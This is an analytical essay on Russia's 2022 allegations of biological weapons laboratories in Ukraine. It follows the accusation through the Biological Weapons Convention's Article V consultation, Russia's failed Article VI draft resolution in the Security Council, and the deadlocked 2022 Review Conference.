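Britain chaired a preparatory session on 27 July, and the meeting opened formally in Geneva on 26 August. The substantive discussions took place in eight closed sessions between 5 and 9 September, chaired by György Molnár of Hungary. They were attended by 89 members and by Syria, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. Nobody kept summary records, but delegations could publish their statements and documents, and many did.

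In *Biological weapon allegations*, Lentzos says Russia concentrated on four subjects: a collection of germs in Odesa, a Turkish drone, an American patent and the Pentagon's funding. Russia also emphasized research on wild animals.

### The germ collection in Odesa

The first charge concerned the Mechnikov Anti-Plague Institute in Odesa. Russia had obtained a report by Ukrainian health ministry inspectors on the institute's collection. The Russian Federation's *Questions to Ukraine regarding compliance with obligations* (2022) lists 654 strains: 422 of cholera, 189 of tularaemia (rabbit fever), 32 of anthrax and 11 of brucellosis. The inspectors had found no documents to justify keeping so many tubes of the same strains, and noted that only one research project in 2018 had used the living collection. Ukraine had had no recent mass outbreaks of these diseases, so Russia concluded that the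 types and quantities had no peaceful justification, which is the test in Article I.

This was Russia's best argument, because it applied the treaty's test to an authentic-looking Ukrainian document. But Russia handled the figures carelessly. It described 422 and 32 as numbers of strains in its questions to Ukraine, but as numbers of "storage units" in its questions to the United States. It asked Ukraine to explain "more than two thousand storage units", but its figures reach that total only if strains are added to units, which may count some material twice. It also dated the inspectors' report to February 2018 but their visit to December 2018.

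The British ambassador, Aidan Liddle, presented his government's technical assessment on 7 September. He called "storage unit" an ambiguous and misleading term and found the number of samples normal for the region (Liddle 2022, *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Article 5 Formal Consultative Meeting, September 2022*). Ukraine had recorded 32 incidents of anthrax infection between 1997 and 2022 and a cholera epidemic in 1994 and 1995. He added that a country may have good reasons to study a germ that is not causing outbreaks at home, such as preparing for an outbreak or working with foreign researchers.

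Liddle's explanation is convincing on the types of germ. A laboratory that waited for an epidemic before obtaining the germ would be of little use in diagnosing the first patients. He was less convincing on quantities, since he argued that the collection was justifiable "irrespective of the size", although Article I does refer to quantities. He also did not discuss the missing paperwork. Some of it may be explained by Russia's own paper, which says that some of the material came from a defunct company, Bioprom, that had used it for diagnostic and similar products. In 2002 the institute and the company had planned to check which strains were worth keeping, but they never did. That looks much more like poor management than a weapons stockpile.

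### Birds, bats and wild boar

Russia also objected to two projects, UP-4 and P-781, that studied infections in migratory birds and in bats. It argued that the animals "can be considered as delivery means" for a weapon and noted that the areas under study included regions on its border.

The evidence was a preliminary research proposal from a veterinary institute in Kharkiv and a slide about the risk of new infections from insect-eating bats in Ukraine and Georgia. Liddle's experts found nothing in either about using animals as weapons. He pointed out that many countries, including Russia, carry out such studies. The United States explained that the bird projects contributed to an international effort, encouraged by the WHO, to understand how avian influenza spreads.

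Migrating birds carry bird flu across borders, so giving farmers early warning requires studying the birds' routes. The same knowledge might interest someone planning an attack. But to support its accusation, Russia needed evidence of a plan to release infected animals, and its documents contained none.

Russia also objected to TAP-6, an American-funded project that monitored African swine fever in wild boar near the Russian and Belarusian borders. The disease had cost Russia more than 47 billion roubles between 2008 and 2021. At the end of the same paper, however, Russia described TAP-6 as a project on glanders, a disease of horses. It offered the lack of recorded glanders cases in Ukraine as further proof that the research did not serve public health.

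Russia's complaint rested on a general argument that the programme should have studied the diseases that made Ukrainians ill. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *On the sanitary and epidemiological situation in Ukraine* (2022) judges the laboratories' purpose by the country's health problems, and other Russian papers complain that DTRA ignored measles and rubella. But the 2005 agreement covered germs "that could be used in the development of biological weapons". Measles was a matter for the health ministry's ordinary budget and other donors. Russia treated the programme's focus on weapon-usable germs as evidence of guilt, although the programme existed to control them.

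### A drone and a mosquito patent

Russia claimed that Turkish Bayraktar drones could carry equipment for spraying more than 20 litres of aerosol. Its evidence was a letter about export controls from the manufacturer, Baykar. According to Liddle, Baykar had written explicitly in the letter that the drones did not have that capacity. Anybody who read the letter could see the contradiction, which made the drone charge the weakest of the main ones. Russia also claimed to have recovered drones with 30-litre tanks in Ukraine. Liddle said the drones in the Russian documents appeared to be crop sprayers made by the Chinese company DJI and supplied under a Chinese aid and investment scheme.

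Russia also objected to US patent 8,967,029, granted in March 2015 for an unmanned aircraft that would release infected mosquitoes over enemy troops. The inventor claimed that the disease could "wipe out 100 percent" of them. Article IV of the BWC requires each member to prohibit and prevent such weapons on its territory, and Russia asked how the patent complied with this. It argued that American law requires a patent to describe the actual machine completely, so somebody must already have developed the mosquito container and could manufacture it at once.

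The United States replied that a patent lets its owner stop others from doing certain things with an invention but gives the owner no right to produce it. Other members, including Russia, had granted similar patents. The United States suggested that members discuss how patent offices should identify and deal with such applications.

The reply refutes Russia's inference, because a patent can describe a machine that nobody has built. Russia also produced no evidence connecting the patent with Ukraine. But the question was reasonable, and the offer of a discussion was a tacit admission that patent offices could handle these applications better. The question was probably the only item in the dossier that could have led to useful work between willing governments.

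### The agreement and the "secret" papers

Russia's most clearly legal argument concerned the 2005 agreement. It argued that the sharing clause would create "legal prerequisites" for a breach of Article I if American requests for strains favoured germs that were unusually virulent or resistant to antibiotics. The argument depends on such requests, and Russia cited none. Its papers were also inconsistent about secrecy. Russia wrote in one paper that results became sensitive "by default" and in another that they "may have a limited and closed nature". The second claim is much weaker and would be unremarkable for laboratories that hold anthrax.

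Russia also quoted a memo from the Kherson office of Ukraine's own security service. The officers warned that the Pentagon's projects aimed to control Ukrainian laboratories and would give foreigners access to them. This shows that some Ukrainian officials distrusted the programme. But the officers also feared that somebody might use the data to accuse Ukraine of developing biological weapons. They probably would not have written that if they had known of a real weapons programme, though a regional office might not have known of one.

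The documents were less secret than Russia claimed. It presented many of them as classified papers from captured laboratories, but Zanders found that detailed descriptions of the projects, including their funding and contractors, had been freely available for years, some on the website of the American embassy in Kyiv. Congress had discussed the funding in open hearings, the researchers had published scientific papers, and the United States had described its foreign projects in reports to the BWC's members.

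Russia did have a fair complaint that the annual American declarations left out work abroad, which a reader would have to look for in other reports. But Russia was in a poor position to press the point, since it does not publish its own declarations and Ukraine does.

### Who took which side

Russia presented its case on 5 September, and Ukraine and the United States answered that day and the next. Forty-two members made national statements on 7 September, followed by Syria. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) welcomes the three governments' attempts to clarify their positions and records that members reached no consensus on the outcome. The result was formally much the same as in Cuba's 1997 case.

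The published statements are more informative. Lentzos used them, along with press releases and joint statements, to sort the 90 states present as follows.

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Accused the United States and Ukraine of a breach (Russia) | 1 |
| Supported Russia's questions or its right to ask them, without alleging a breach | 8 |
| Rejected the allegations | 42 |
| Supported the treaty and its procedures but took no side | 12 |
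| Attended without publishing a position | 25 |
| The accused governments | 2 |

Soon after the meeting, Littlewood and Lentzos (2022) emphasised in *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters* that no other government had joined Russia in alleging a breach. Eight gave partial support: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. China went furthest and added its own list of questions for the United States. Iran did little more than defend Russia's right to call the meeting and ask for transparent answers.

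Seven of these states, all except Iran, joined Russia in a closing statement, published by the Russian Foreign Ministry as *Joint Statement on the Results of the Consultative meeting* (2022). The eight signatories declared that questions about American military biological activities "still remain unresolved" and that they had not received "exhaustive explanations that could completely allay the doubts". Completely allaying doubts is a very demanding standard, because a suspicious government can always say that some doubt remains. The signatories also called for the use of every procedure in the treaty, including Article VI.

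Of the 42 states that rejected the charge, 35 spoke through or aligned themselves with a European Union statement. Switzerland found the Russian conclusions "neither convincing nor credible", and Norway said it had heard nothing that came close to substantiating them.

Thirty-seven states took no public side. South Africa and Chile hinted that Russia was misusing the procedure, and others asked for proper verification. Iraq and Jordan had signed a joint statement praising threat reduction work a week earlier, but said nothing on the record in Geneva. Lentzos suspects that some of the silent governments stated their views privately and kept quiet in public for political reasons, so their silence is poor evidence for either side.

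Both main parties nevertheless claimed success. The American spokesman, Price (2022), reported in *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention* that more than 35 of the 42 countries that spoke had noted the importance of the kind of work the programme did. Those countries were not necessarily rejecting Russia's charge, since a government can approve of disease surveillance and still want questions answered.

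The Russian figures are more misleading. A briefing by the Russian Ministry of Defence (2024) gives 22 states that "voted for or took a neutral position" and 21 that "voted against", but the official report records no vote. The ministry counted only the 43 delegations that spoke, which leaves out many states that had endorsed the European Union statement without speaking, and it grouped the neutral states with Russia's supporters. Russia could present a heavy defeat as a narrow win because there was no agreed finding to contradict it.

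### The statement that came before the answers

On the first day of the September sessions, delegates discovered that Russia was already circulating a draft of the closing statement to possible co-sponsors. According to Ward, the draft concluded that Ukraine and the United States had failed to answer the questions, although they had not yet begun their presentation. Belarus presented the finished statement on the last day.

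Ward's description of the draft comes from an accused government, though Zanders also reports that Russia was circulating a text deploring the outcome. If Ward described the draft accurately, it is the clearest evidence that Russia did not intend to be persuaded, because Russia could not have known on the first day whether the answers would be adequate. Diplomats often prepare closing texts in advance, and a draft that merely called for further talks would have meant little. One diplomat described the proceedings to Zanders as ugly, with Russia repeatedly interrupting speakers who mentioned the war, and another thought that Russia had no interest in obtaining answers.

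### Answered or unanswered?

Think Global Health judged the consultation favourably soon after it ended. The meeting produced at least 71 public documents, including 36 statements by individual members or groups, and most of those statements rejected Russia's allegations. The public had received only a procedural report from the 1997 consultation. Anyone can now compare Russia's claims with the replies, which makes it harder for a government to misrepresent what happened. The article recommended that members also publish a substantive account of the debate, with a list of all the evidence, and be at least as open in future consultations.

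Zanders was much more pessimistic. Ukraine and the United States had prepared answers to the concerns Russia had notified them of, but the Russian delegation kept raising others. He concludes that the two governments "could never adequately address the accusations" under those conditions. Each answer took research, translation and experts' time, while Russia could raise a new question with very little effort.

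The head of the Russian delegation, Konstantin Vorontsov, disagreed, saying at the end of the consultations that "the overwhelming majority" of Russia's claims had "gone unanswered". China later agreed that the United States and Ukraine had not answered fully. Liddle, by contrast, called their response exhaustive and saw no remaining cause for concern.

Vorontsov's claim is wrong about the main charges if "unanswered" has its ordinary meaning. The charges about the collection, the birds and bats, the drones, the patents and the funding all received specific public replies. Russia was entitled to find those replies inadequate, but that is a different complaint, and Russia would have had to explain what was wrong with them. The smaller points scattered through a large dossier are harder to judge. The United States and Ukraine may well have passed over some of them, and Russia did not always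 make clear what it was asking. Its *Questions to the United States* contains no direct question and ends with a demand that the Americans "remedy the situation".

An honest investigator who receives an answer about a germ collection will often have more questions about it, so new questions alone don't show bad faith. The signs of bad faith are changing the subject instead of following up the answers, and never dropping a point. Russia kept changing the subject, and it did not concede even the drone claim, which its own document contradicted.

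Members had not agreed on a final list of questions or a date after which Russia could not add more, and nobody had the authority to rule that a reply was sufficient. Under these rules, the accuser alone decides when the consultation has succeeded, so it can keep pressing an accusation indefinitely.

The public record is still worth having because it gave other governments something to judge by, though it probably could not have changed Russia's position. Five of the governments that rejected the charge also had seats on the Security Council. The record did not end the dispute. In September 2022 Vorontsov named Article VI as the next step, and Russia lodged its complaint on 24 October. In August 2023 Russia submitted another paper of questions to a working group on strengthening the treaty and maintained that a member could start Article V proceedings as many times as it liked.

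## The Article VI complaint before the Security Council, October and November 2022

Russia lodged its complaint on 24 October 2022, in a letter from Vassily Nebenzia to the president of the Security Council. According to the commentary in Arms Control Law, the 309-page filing contained a summary of Russia's grievances, lists of questions for Ukraine and the United States, links to the papers from Geneva, and everything Russia had shown at press conferences and earlier Council meetings. In the letter, as summarised in Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), Russia argued that the two governments had not provided the "necessary explanations" that could completely allay its concerns. Russia and seven other states had used much the same standard in their closing statement in September.

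The main new item was a draft resolution to set up an inquiry. Article VI gives a complaining state no right to choose the investigators, write their mandate or set their deadline. Russia could propose these terms because it had a seat on the Council. A treaty member without a seat could have sent the same letter but would have needed a Council member to bring its draft to a vote. *Russia sends complaint about US biolabs in Ukraine to UN Security Council* (2022), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, described the laboratories as American, although Ukraine owned and ran them.

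### An inquiry by fifteen governments

Under the draft, the Council would have set up a commission of all fifteen members to investigate the complaint. It was to report, with recommendations, by 30 November, and the BWC's members were to hear the results at their review conference, which opened on 28 November. According to the UN press summary *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance of Biological Weapons* (2022), the Secretary-General and the treaty's small support unit would have helped within their existing mandates. The draft did not specify who would chair the commission, how it would reach decisions, which sites it could visit or what would count as proof.

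Russia, the accuser, and the United States, one of the accused, would both have investigated the accusation as members of this commission. Ukraine, where all the laboratories were, would have had no seat. There are good reasons to keep an accused state off an investigating body, but the draft excluded only Ukraine, which was not on the Council.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, presented the membership as an advantage, telling the Council that Western countries disliked a commission of all fifteen members because they wanted to decide alone for the whole international community. A broad membership does have some value, since a panel of American allies would not have convinced Moscow or Beijing. But these fifteen governments had been arguing about the accusation since March. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have blocked any finding against it, and Russia could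 have blocked any finding clearing it. A majority decision would only have shown which governments believed Russia, which was already clear from Geneva.

The timetable was also unrealistic. The vote on 2 November left 28 days to agree on working methods, investigate and write a report. Checking the records of the 654 strains in Odesa would have been a large job by itself. The deadline seems to have been set to fit the diplomatic calendar, and Zanders believes Russia wanted conclusions to present to the review conference.

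Five days after the vote, Russia acknowledged in a proposal to the review conference, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (2022), that members had never adopted "specific procedures to initiate and conduct investigations under Article VI". It suggested that a group of government experts write them, meeting for two weeks a year, deciding by consensus and reporting in 2026. Russia had asked fifteen governments to complete an investigation in four weeks without these procedures, which it expected experts to need about four years to write.

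### Who could enter the laboratories, and what they could have proved

On 27 October Nebenzia told the Council that the draft aimed at "establishing and dispatching" a commission. Zanders points out that "dispatching" was the only hint of visits to Ukraine, and that the word appears in neither the letter nor the draft.

A UN team would have needed Ukraine's permission to enter even the occupied areas, and Russia's cooperation to work there. Either government could therefore have blocked a visit and blamed the other.

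Even with access, investigators would have had trouble establishing the chain of custody, the record of who held each piece of evidence and what they did with it. Russian forces had taken the documents months earlier, with no neutral observer present. An investigator arriving in November could not have known whether somebody had added a paper, removed a vial or altered a room. It was also unclear what had happened to the biological materials from the occupied laboratories. Ukraine's delegate told the Council on 27 October that her government had asked Russia many times where they were and what condition they were in, and that Russia had not answered (United Nations).

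Arms Control Law also objects that Russia obtained this evidence only by invading Ukraine in violation of the UN Charter. This is a reason to condemn the invasion and perhaps to deny Russia any benefit from it, but it does not show that the documents were false. Norway and Britain had both examined them in detail and argued that Russia had misread them.

These problems did not affect all of the charges equally. Russia's best argument concerned the germ collection at the Mechnikov institute in Odesa, a city Russian forces never occupied. War permitting, Ukraine could have admitted investigators to compare the collection with the health ministry's inspection report. They could have done this without relying on anything in Russian hands, although the destruction of germs in the first weeks of the war might have left gaps. American and Ukrainian officials also had their own copies of agreements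 and project papers, which investigators could have checked against Russia's.

### What the UN's disarmament office could tell the Council

The debate of 27 October lasted less than an hour and a half. Adedeji Ebo opened it by saying that the UN was unaware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine, as UN officials had already told the Council three times since March. He added that the UN could not investigate on its own, but his office would support an inquiry if the Council started one.

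Several members treated the first of these statements as evidence in Ukraine's favour. Mexico argued that the question should go to the review conference, since the disarmament office had no evidence of a breach. France also cited the UN's lack of information. Zanders thinks the repeated statements strongly influenced the Council's ten elected members.

Ebo's statement did not show that Ukraine had no weapons programme, because an office that cannot investigate would also be unaware of a well-hidden one. The Soviet Union had run a very large hidden programme while it belonged to the treaty. Nebenzia mocked the office's ability to collect information, and on this narrow point he was right. Members could fairly conclude from Ebo's statement only that no UN source supported Russia's claim. The case then depended on Russia's documents, which members could read for themselves.

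Most Western speakers attacked Russia's motives. Norway called the meeting a "stage for the Russian disinformation theatre", Albania suggested the title "Security Council briefing on nothing", and Britain asked how much more "nonsense" members had to endure. According to Zanders, France, Britain and the United States did not address the substance of the allegations or the merits of a commission. That is slightly too harsh on the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, who argued that health laboratories routinely study migratory animals, and that infected birds and bats would threaten Ukraine as much as any other country because they cross borders.

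But she also accused Russia of illegally obtaining Iranian drones and called for an investigation. France accused Russia of using chemical weapons and of protecting Syria when it used them. Council members had met to examine one accusation and made several more, and the Council could not resolve any of them that afternoon.

Some other members were more open to an inquiry. Gabon wanted a transparent, impartial and independent one. Ghana's representative said that impartial investigations by "internationally recognized and mandated bodies" should be the only way to establish such facts. Kenya asked members to use the treaty's mechanisms to remove any ambiguity, and China suggested that the international community could consider invoking Article VI.

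### Two rounds of negotiation and no amendments

Russia held talks on its draft on 26 and 31 October. Article VI had never been used, so some members wanted the text to spell out the commission's mandate, structure and working methods, which later inquiries might copy. According to Security Council Report, Russia apparently did not take up the suggestion, and on 1 November it put forward its original text.

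Polyanskiy blamed Western governments, saying they had "essentially derailed the negotiations" by repeating old talking points and replacing the Council's judgement with their own national assessments. He was partly right, since Security Council Report also found that many members had not engaged with the content of the draft. But other members had made a specific request that Russia could have met. The commentary in Arms Control Law suggests that Russia refused because negotiating a proper mandate would have delayed the vote too long for the commission to report before the review conference ended.

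Russia had little chance of winning the vote. The day before, only China and Gabon looked like possible supporters, though Ghana and Kenya were open to an investigation in principle. Even if all four had joined Russia, the draft would have had only five of the nine votes it needed.

### The vote and the reasons for it

On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the draft. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and all ten elected members abstained: Albania, Brazil, Gabon, Ghana, India, Ireland, Kenya, Mexico, Norway and the United Arab Emirates. Zanders reports that the ten had agreed to abstain so as not to appear divided. The draft needed nine votes in favour, so their abstentions were enough to defeat it however the five permanent members voted.

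The members that abstained held widely different views. Ireland believed the complaint had "no validity" and considered the proposed inquiry neither justifiable nor useful, which would normally be grounds for voting against. Gabon had asked for an inquiry six days earlier and did not explain its abstention. The other members' explanations are therefore more informative than the vote count. They take up most of the meeting record, the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022).

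Mexico gave the most detailed reasons. It did not object in principle to the Council taking up an Article VI complaint, and it did not think the lack of precedent was a reason to dismiss one. But it found that Russia had not supplied credible evidence, and it called the 28-day timetable unrealistic. It also insisted that no state can be "judge and jury" on a commission that claims to be independent, so Russia, as a party to the war, should have no seat. The same principle would exclude the United States as one of the accused, although Mexico did not mention this. Mexico cited as a better model the inspection commission for Iraq that the Council created in 1999, which had detailed terms of reference based on established facts.

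Norway abstained to protect "future good-faith requests under article VI" from a bad first example. It considered the complaint and the draft resolution to be in bad faith, and found that the annexed documents consisted mostly of Russia's own "assertions, interpretations and conclusions". It also objected that the state making the complaint had drafted the Council's response to it.

Brazil was more cautious. After studying the documents and taking part in the Geneva consultations, it concluded that the conditions for an investigation were not met "at the moment", which left room for a better complaint. Brazil wanted members to resume negotiations on a binding verification protocol and, until they had one, to share more information about their research projects.

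Ghana said that a formal investigation required a "compelling prima facie case". Britain had proposed the same test in 1968, without the word "compelling". Ghana also cited the lack of consensus in Geneva, yet it said that no conclusion about Ukraine's programmes was possible until the relevant institutions had assessed them further. These positions are compatible if "prima facie" means enough evidence to justify an inquiry, but Ghana did not name the institutions, and the treaty has none that could make such an assessment.

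China set the lowest threshold. It wanted "any evidence or indications" of a compliance problem to receive full attention and a thorough response from the state concerned. Since Russia's questions "were not fully answered" in September, it considered the request for an investigation "reasonable and legitimate". China did not say that Ukraine or the United States had broken the treaty. The commentary in Arms Control Law suggests that China also had its own interest, because a commission modelled on Council membership would always include China, even if China were the accused. This is plausible but speculative, because the draft would have created a commission for one case only, and China would have gained a permanent place only if the Council had reused that model later.

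Most of the remaining explanations concerned procedure or cooperation. The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on what should trigger an Article VI inquiry and how it should work. India preferred consultation between the parties, along with a verification protocol. Kenya worried that accusations would breed mistrust of shared biological research and wanted UN staff whom all the parties trusted to conduct any investigation.

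### Does a repeated complaint need new evidence?

Zanders thinks the debate established an expectation that a state that fails to convince the other treaty members under Article V has to bring substantial additional evidence if it then goes to the Council. He attributes this view to several elected Council members.

The record supports a weaker claim, that some members thought Russia's evidence was poor and that presenting it again had not improved it. Norway said members had already dealt with the same accusations in September. Ireland had found no credible evidence either in Geneva or in the papers sent to the Council, and Albania told Russia that it still had to provide convincing information. France, a permanent member, came closest to demanding new evidence when it said Russia itself had made clear that it had none, but no member proposed a general rule.

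In Arms Control Law, Zanders proposes that the treaty's members bar states from supporting an Article VI complaint with evidence that a formal consultative body has already found "inconclusive, deficient or insufficient". This rule would not have stopped Russia, because the Geneva meeting had made no such finding.

It would be dangerous for members to read the rule more loosely, so that evidence counts as inconclusive whenever a meeting reaches no conclusion. An accused state could block a finding in Geneva and then argue that the same evidence was no longer good enough for the Council. A government with a sound case would do better to skip Article V and go straight to the Council, where its evidence would still count as new.

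Members could avoid this by asking a complainant that has already used Article V to explain in its complaint why it finds the replies inadequate. An honest accuser could do so with the evidence it already had. Russia, for instance, would have had to explain why it still relied on the Turkish drone manufacturer's letter after Britain had pointed out that the letter contradicted the charge.

### Was there a veto?

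Three permanent members voted against the draft, but the Council's president, Harold Agyeman of Ghana, declared that it had failed "to obtain the required number of votes". He did not use the usual formula for a veto, which is that a draft was not adopted "owing to the negative vote of a permanent member".

Writing in Arms Control Law in November 2022, Zanders inferred from this that the vote had been procedural. If so, nine votes would have been enough to start the inquiry, and France, Britain and the United States could not have vetoed it. This would matter to any state that wants to complain about a permanent member, because that member could not veto an inquiry either.

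Agyeman's wording as president does not support the inference, because he would have used the same words whether the draft was procedural or substantive. A draft with two votes in favour fails either way, and no veto is needed to defeat it. Security Council Report explained before the meeting that a permanent member's vote against a draft is not a veto if the draft lacks nine votes in favour. It also discussed Russia's draft as a non-procedural matter.

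Zanders's second argument is based on Russia's letter, which asked the Council to meet to consider the draft resolution rather than the complaint. In his view, the Council therefore never took up the substance of the complaint and voted only on setting up a committee of its own members, a typical procedural decision. But Nebenzia said on 27 October that he had requested the meeting to consider the complaint, and members spent that afternoon discussing whether the evidence justified an inquiry.

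Precedents differ on whether ordering an investigation is a procedural matter. The Soviet veto in July 1952 of the Red Cross inquiry on Korea implies that the Council treated that investigation as a matter of substance. In 1959 it set up a subcommittee of four of its own members to inquire into the situation in Laos, and the president ruled, over Soviet objections, that the vote was procedural. Russia's proposed commission resembled the Laos subcommittee in its membership and the Korean inquiry in its subject.

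Diplomats also disagreed afterwards about whether the draft was substantive. Representatives of several elected members told Zanders they shared his reading, but at least one permanent member said its lawyers had judged the draft substantive. The general view today is that a decision to investigate a dispute is substantive, and a permanent member facing an inquiry would insist on that. Only a draft with nine votes in favour and a permanent member against would settle the question for Article VI.

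### Would the obligatory abstention rule have mattered?

If the vote was substantive, the obligatory abstention rule in Article 27(3) of the UN Charter becomes relevant. It requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a decision under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, so that states do not judge their own cases. The rule does not apply to procedural votes or to decisions under Chapter VII, which covers threats to peace and measures such as sanctions.

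Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain from Security Council decisions made under Chapter VI. There is a good argument that this rule applied on 2 November. Russia accused the United States of breaking a treaty and the United States denied it, which is a dispute in the ordinary sense. Article 34 of Chapter VI allows the Council to investigate any dispute that might endanger peace. Russia's draft did not name a chapter and used no language resembling Chapter VII's. The Council did meet under the agenda item "Threats to international peace and security", but an agenda title does not determine the legal basis of a resolution. On this reading, Russia and the United States should both have abstained, but both voted and nobody objected.

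The result would have been the same if they had followed the rule. Without those two votes, the count would have been one in favour and two against, with twelve abstentions. The table shows this count and two hypothetical votes in which the elected members supported the inquiry, on the assumption that the decision was substantive.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
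| As it happened | 2 | 3 | 10 | Fails for lack of votes |
| Russia and the United States abstain | 1 | 2 | 12 | Fails for lack of votes |
| Both abstain, and all ten elected members vote in favour | 11 | 2 | 2 | France and the United Kingdom veto it |
| The same, but France and the United Kingdom also abstain | 11 | 0 | 4 | Passes |

The rule would have removed the American veto, but as the third row shows, either France or the United Kingdom could still have blocked the inquiry. Russia had not accused them, so they were not parties to the dispute. The rule would help a complainant only if at least nine Council members outside the dispute supported an inquiry and no permanent member outside the dispute opposed it. It would also take away the complainant's own vote if the complainant sat on the Council.

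The rule protects smaller states even less. If Russia had complained about Ukraine alone, the United States would arguably not have been a party to the dispute, so it could have vetoed an inquiry on Ukraine's behalf. If an inquiry went ahead and found a breach, any coercive measures would come under Chapter VII, where an accused permanent member would regain its veto.

Applying the rule would have been difficult. Members followed it about a dozen times between 1946 and 1960, and almost never since. In 1971 the International Court of Justice explained that the Council must first determine that a dispute exists and which members are parties to it. A permanent member would probably claim a veto over that decision too. Governments have complained about the rule's neglect often enough that it is hard to say it no longer has legal force, but the Council has never formally voted on whether it applies.

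After Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Norway said that Russia, as a party to a dispute, should have abstained. Norway did not repeat the point in November. Under a 1976 ruling, members must challenge another member's right to vote before the vote takes place, and Russia was the only speaker before the vote on 2 November.

The United States missed an easy opportunity to challenge Russia to abstain. The draft was certain to fail, so the American delegation could have abstained itself and cited the rule. It probably chose not to because it would then have faced the same demand in later disputes where its veto mattered.

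### The dispute over whether to investigate anyway

The main argument for an inquiry was that refusing one would leave the accusation unresolved. Before the vote, Polyanskiy told the Council that Western countries were "simply fearful" of a commission. Afterwards, he said that Russia's evidence "still requires clarification". Many listeners would find the first claim plausible, since people often assume that anyone who refuses an investigation has something to hide. Ukraine and the United States could cite their answers in Geneva and the support of many governments, but they had no independent report.

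It is also somewhat circular to require strong evidence before an investigation whose purpose is to find evidence. When weapons are produced in secret, even an honest accuser may have only fragments. A Council that required near-proof would reject true complaints along with false ones. This is a good argument for a low threshold, such as Ghana's without the word "compelling". But Russia's complaint arguably failed even that test. Russia had shown its documents to 89 members in Geneva, and the governments that published detailed examinations of them found ordinary public health work.

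France, Britain and the United States argued that an inquiry was pointless because Russia would reject any result it disliked. Russia's conduct in September supports their argument. So does the record on Syria, where Russia, Iran and China dismissed the scientific findings of investigators from the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspection body, according to the commentary in Arms Control Law. But a credible report might have persuaded some of the thirty-seven states that had taken no public side in Geneva, even if Russia rejected it.

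Russia's commission would probably have ended in rival conclusions, and Russia could then have presented its own version at the review conference as the work of a Security Council inquiry. The elected members also had reason to fear the precedent, because the treaty's members rely heavily on precedent when they lack rules. In 2022 they chose Hungary to chair the consultative meeting partly because it had chaired the previous review conference, as Britain had when it was chosen in 1997. A commission that included the accuser and a powerful accused state could easily have become the model for the next complaint, even though the Council is not bound by its earlier decisions and could have said that the commission set no precedent.

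The Council was right to refuse if its only choice was between this inquiry and none. But a different resolution could have asked the Secretary-General to appoint experts from countries with no stake in the war, given them enough time, and sent them first to Odesa with Ukraine's consent. It could also have asked Russia to hand over its original documents and account for the missing germs. None of this would have required amending the treaty, since the Council already has the power to investigate.

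Such a mission would have required Ukraine to admit outsiders to laboratories holding dangerous pathogens during a war, and the UN to assemble a team from scratch. It would also have let Russia obtain an investigation by making a weak accusation. These may have been sufficient reasons not to propose it. But the American draft of 1952 had forced the Soviet Union to publicly veto an outside inquiry. In 2022 the Council voted only on Russia's draft, so Russia never had to choose between accepting independent investigators and blocking them.

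## What became of the accusation after the vote, 2022 to 2026

Within four weeks of losing the vote, Russia had a new audience at the treaty's Ninth Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022. The treaty's members make their main decisions about it at these conferences, by consensus. Russia could therefore block any text alone, whereas it had needed nine votes in the Security Council to start an inquiry.

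### A review conference without a review

Review conferences normally end with a final declaration in which members record, article by article, how they have carried out the treaty. *Diplomacy disrupted* (Sundelson, Gronvall and colleagues, 2025) describes how members deadlocked in 2022 over what to write about Articles V and VI. Russia insisted on a statement that its concerns about Ukraine remained unresolved. Other delegations, including the American and Ukrainian ones, wanted to record only that Russia had used both articles that year. With time running short, the conference president, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, dropped the whole declaration.

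The Russian delegation blamed the "destructive and politicized position of one country", meaning the United States. Under a consensus rule either side could have ended the deadlock by giving way, so the charge is not absurd. But on 1 November, the day before the Security Council voted, Russia had accepted neutral wording on much the same subject. According to Lentzos, in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*, the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted its annual resolution on the treaty that day without a vote. A new paragraph stated that Russia had requested the consultative meeting and presented its questions, that Ukraine and the United States had responded, and that members had reached no consensus. One more sentence about the Security Council would have brought this paragraph up to date, but Russia apparently wanted more in December than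 it had accepted in November.

The conference still set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, with 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026 and a mandate that includes compliance and verification. Members also added a fourth post to the treaty's three-person support unit. Bencini said this was "as far as we could go". Richard Guthrie, who has followed the treaty for many years, thought losing the declaration's overarching political statement was perhaps more serious than losing the article-by-article review.

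Russia also left the Eastern European Group, one of the regional groups that take turns nominating the president, and formed a new group with itself as the only member. It told the conference that the move applied only to this treaty.

### Timing the argument

Annie Sundelson, a researcher at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, listened to all the public recordings of the conference and timed every statement connected with Russia's allegations about laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia. She counted direct arguments over the allegations, veiled references to them, debate on related Russian proposals and on the wording about Articles V and VI, and interruptions on points of order. These took 184.95 minutes, or 5.47% of the recorded time. Russia spoke for less than half of that time (83.5 minutes), and other delegations and the chair used the rest.

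Speakers spent 49 minutes presenting the allegations as legitimate and 45.1 minutes presenting them as unfounded. Russia accounted for 46.4 of the 49 minutes and China for the rest. Many countries rejected the allegations, but only the United States and Georgia did so in statements longer than three minutes. Most of the others spoke for less than a minute and said little except that members had dealt with the matter in September. Sundelson and colleagues doubt that such brief dismissals were very effective, because psychological research suggests that people give up a false belief more readily when they hear a detailed alternative explanation.

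Three hours was not much time for the first Article VI complaint in the treaty's history, at a conference meant to review that article. The study describes the time as in some ways wasted, because the allegations were unfounded and members had already held a separate meeting on them. Even so, losing 5% of the timetable would not have ruined the conference. The true figure is probably higher, since six of the 30 formal sessions were wholly or partly closed and nobody recorded the informal talks.

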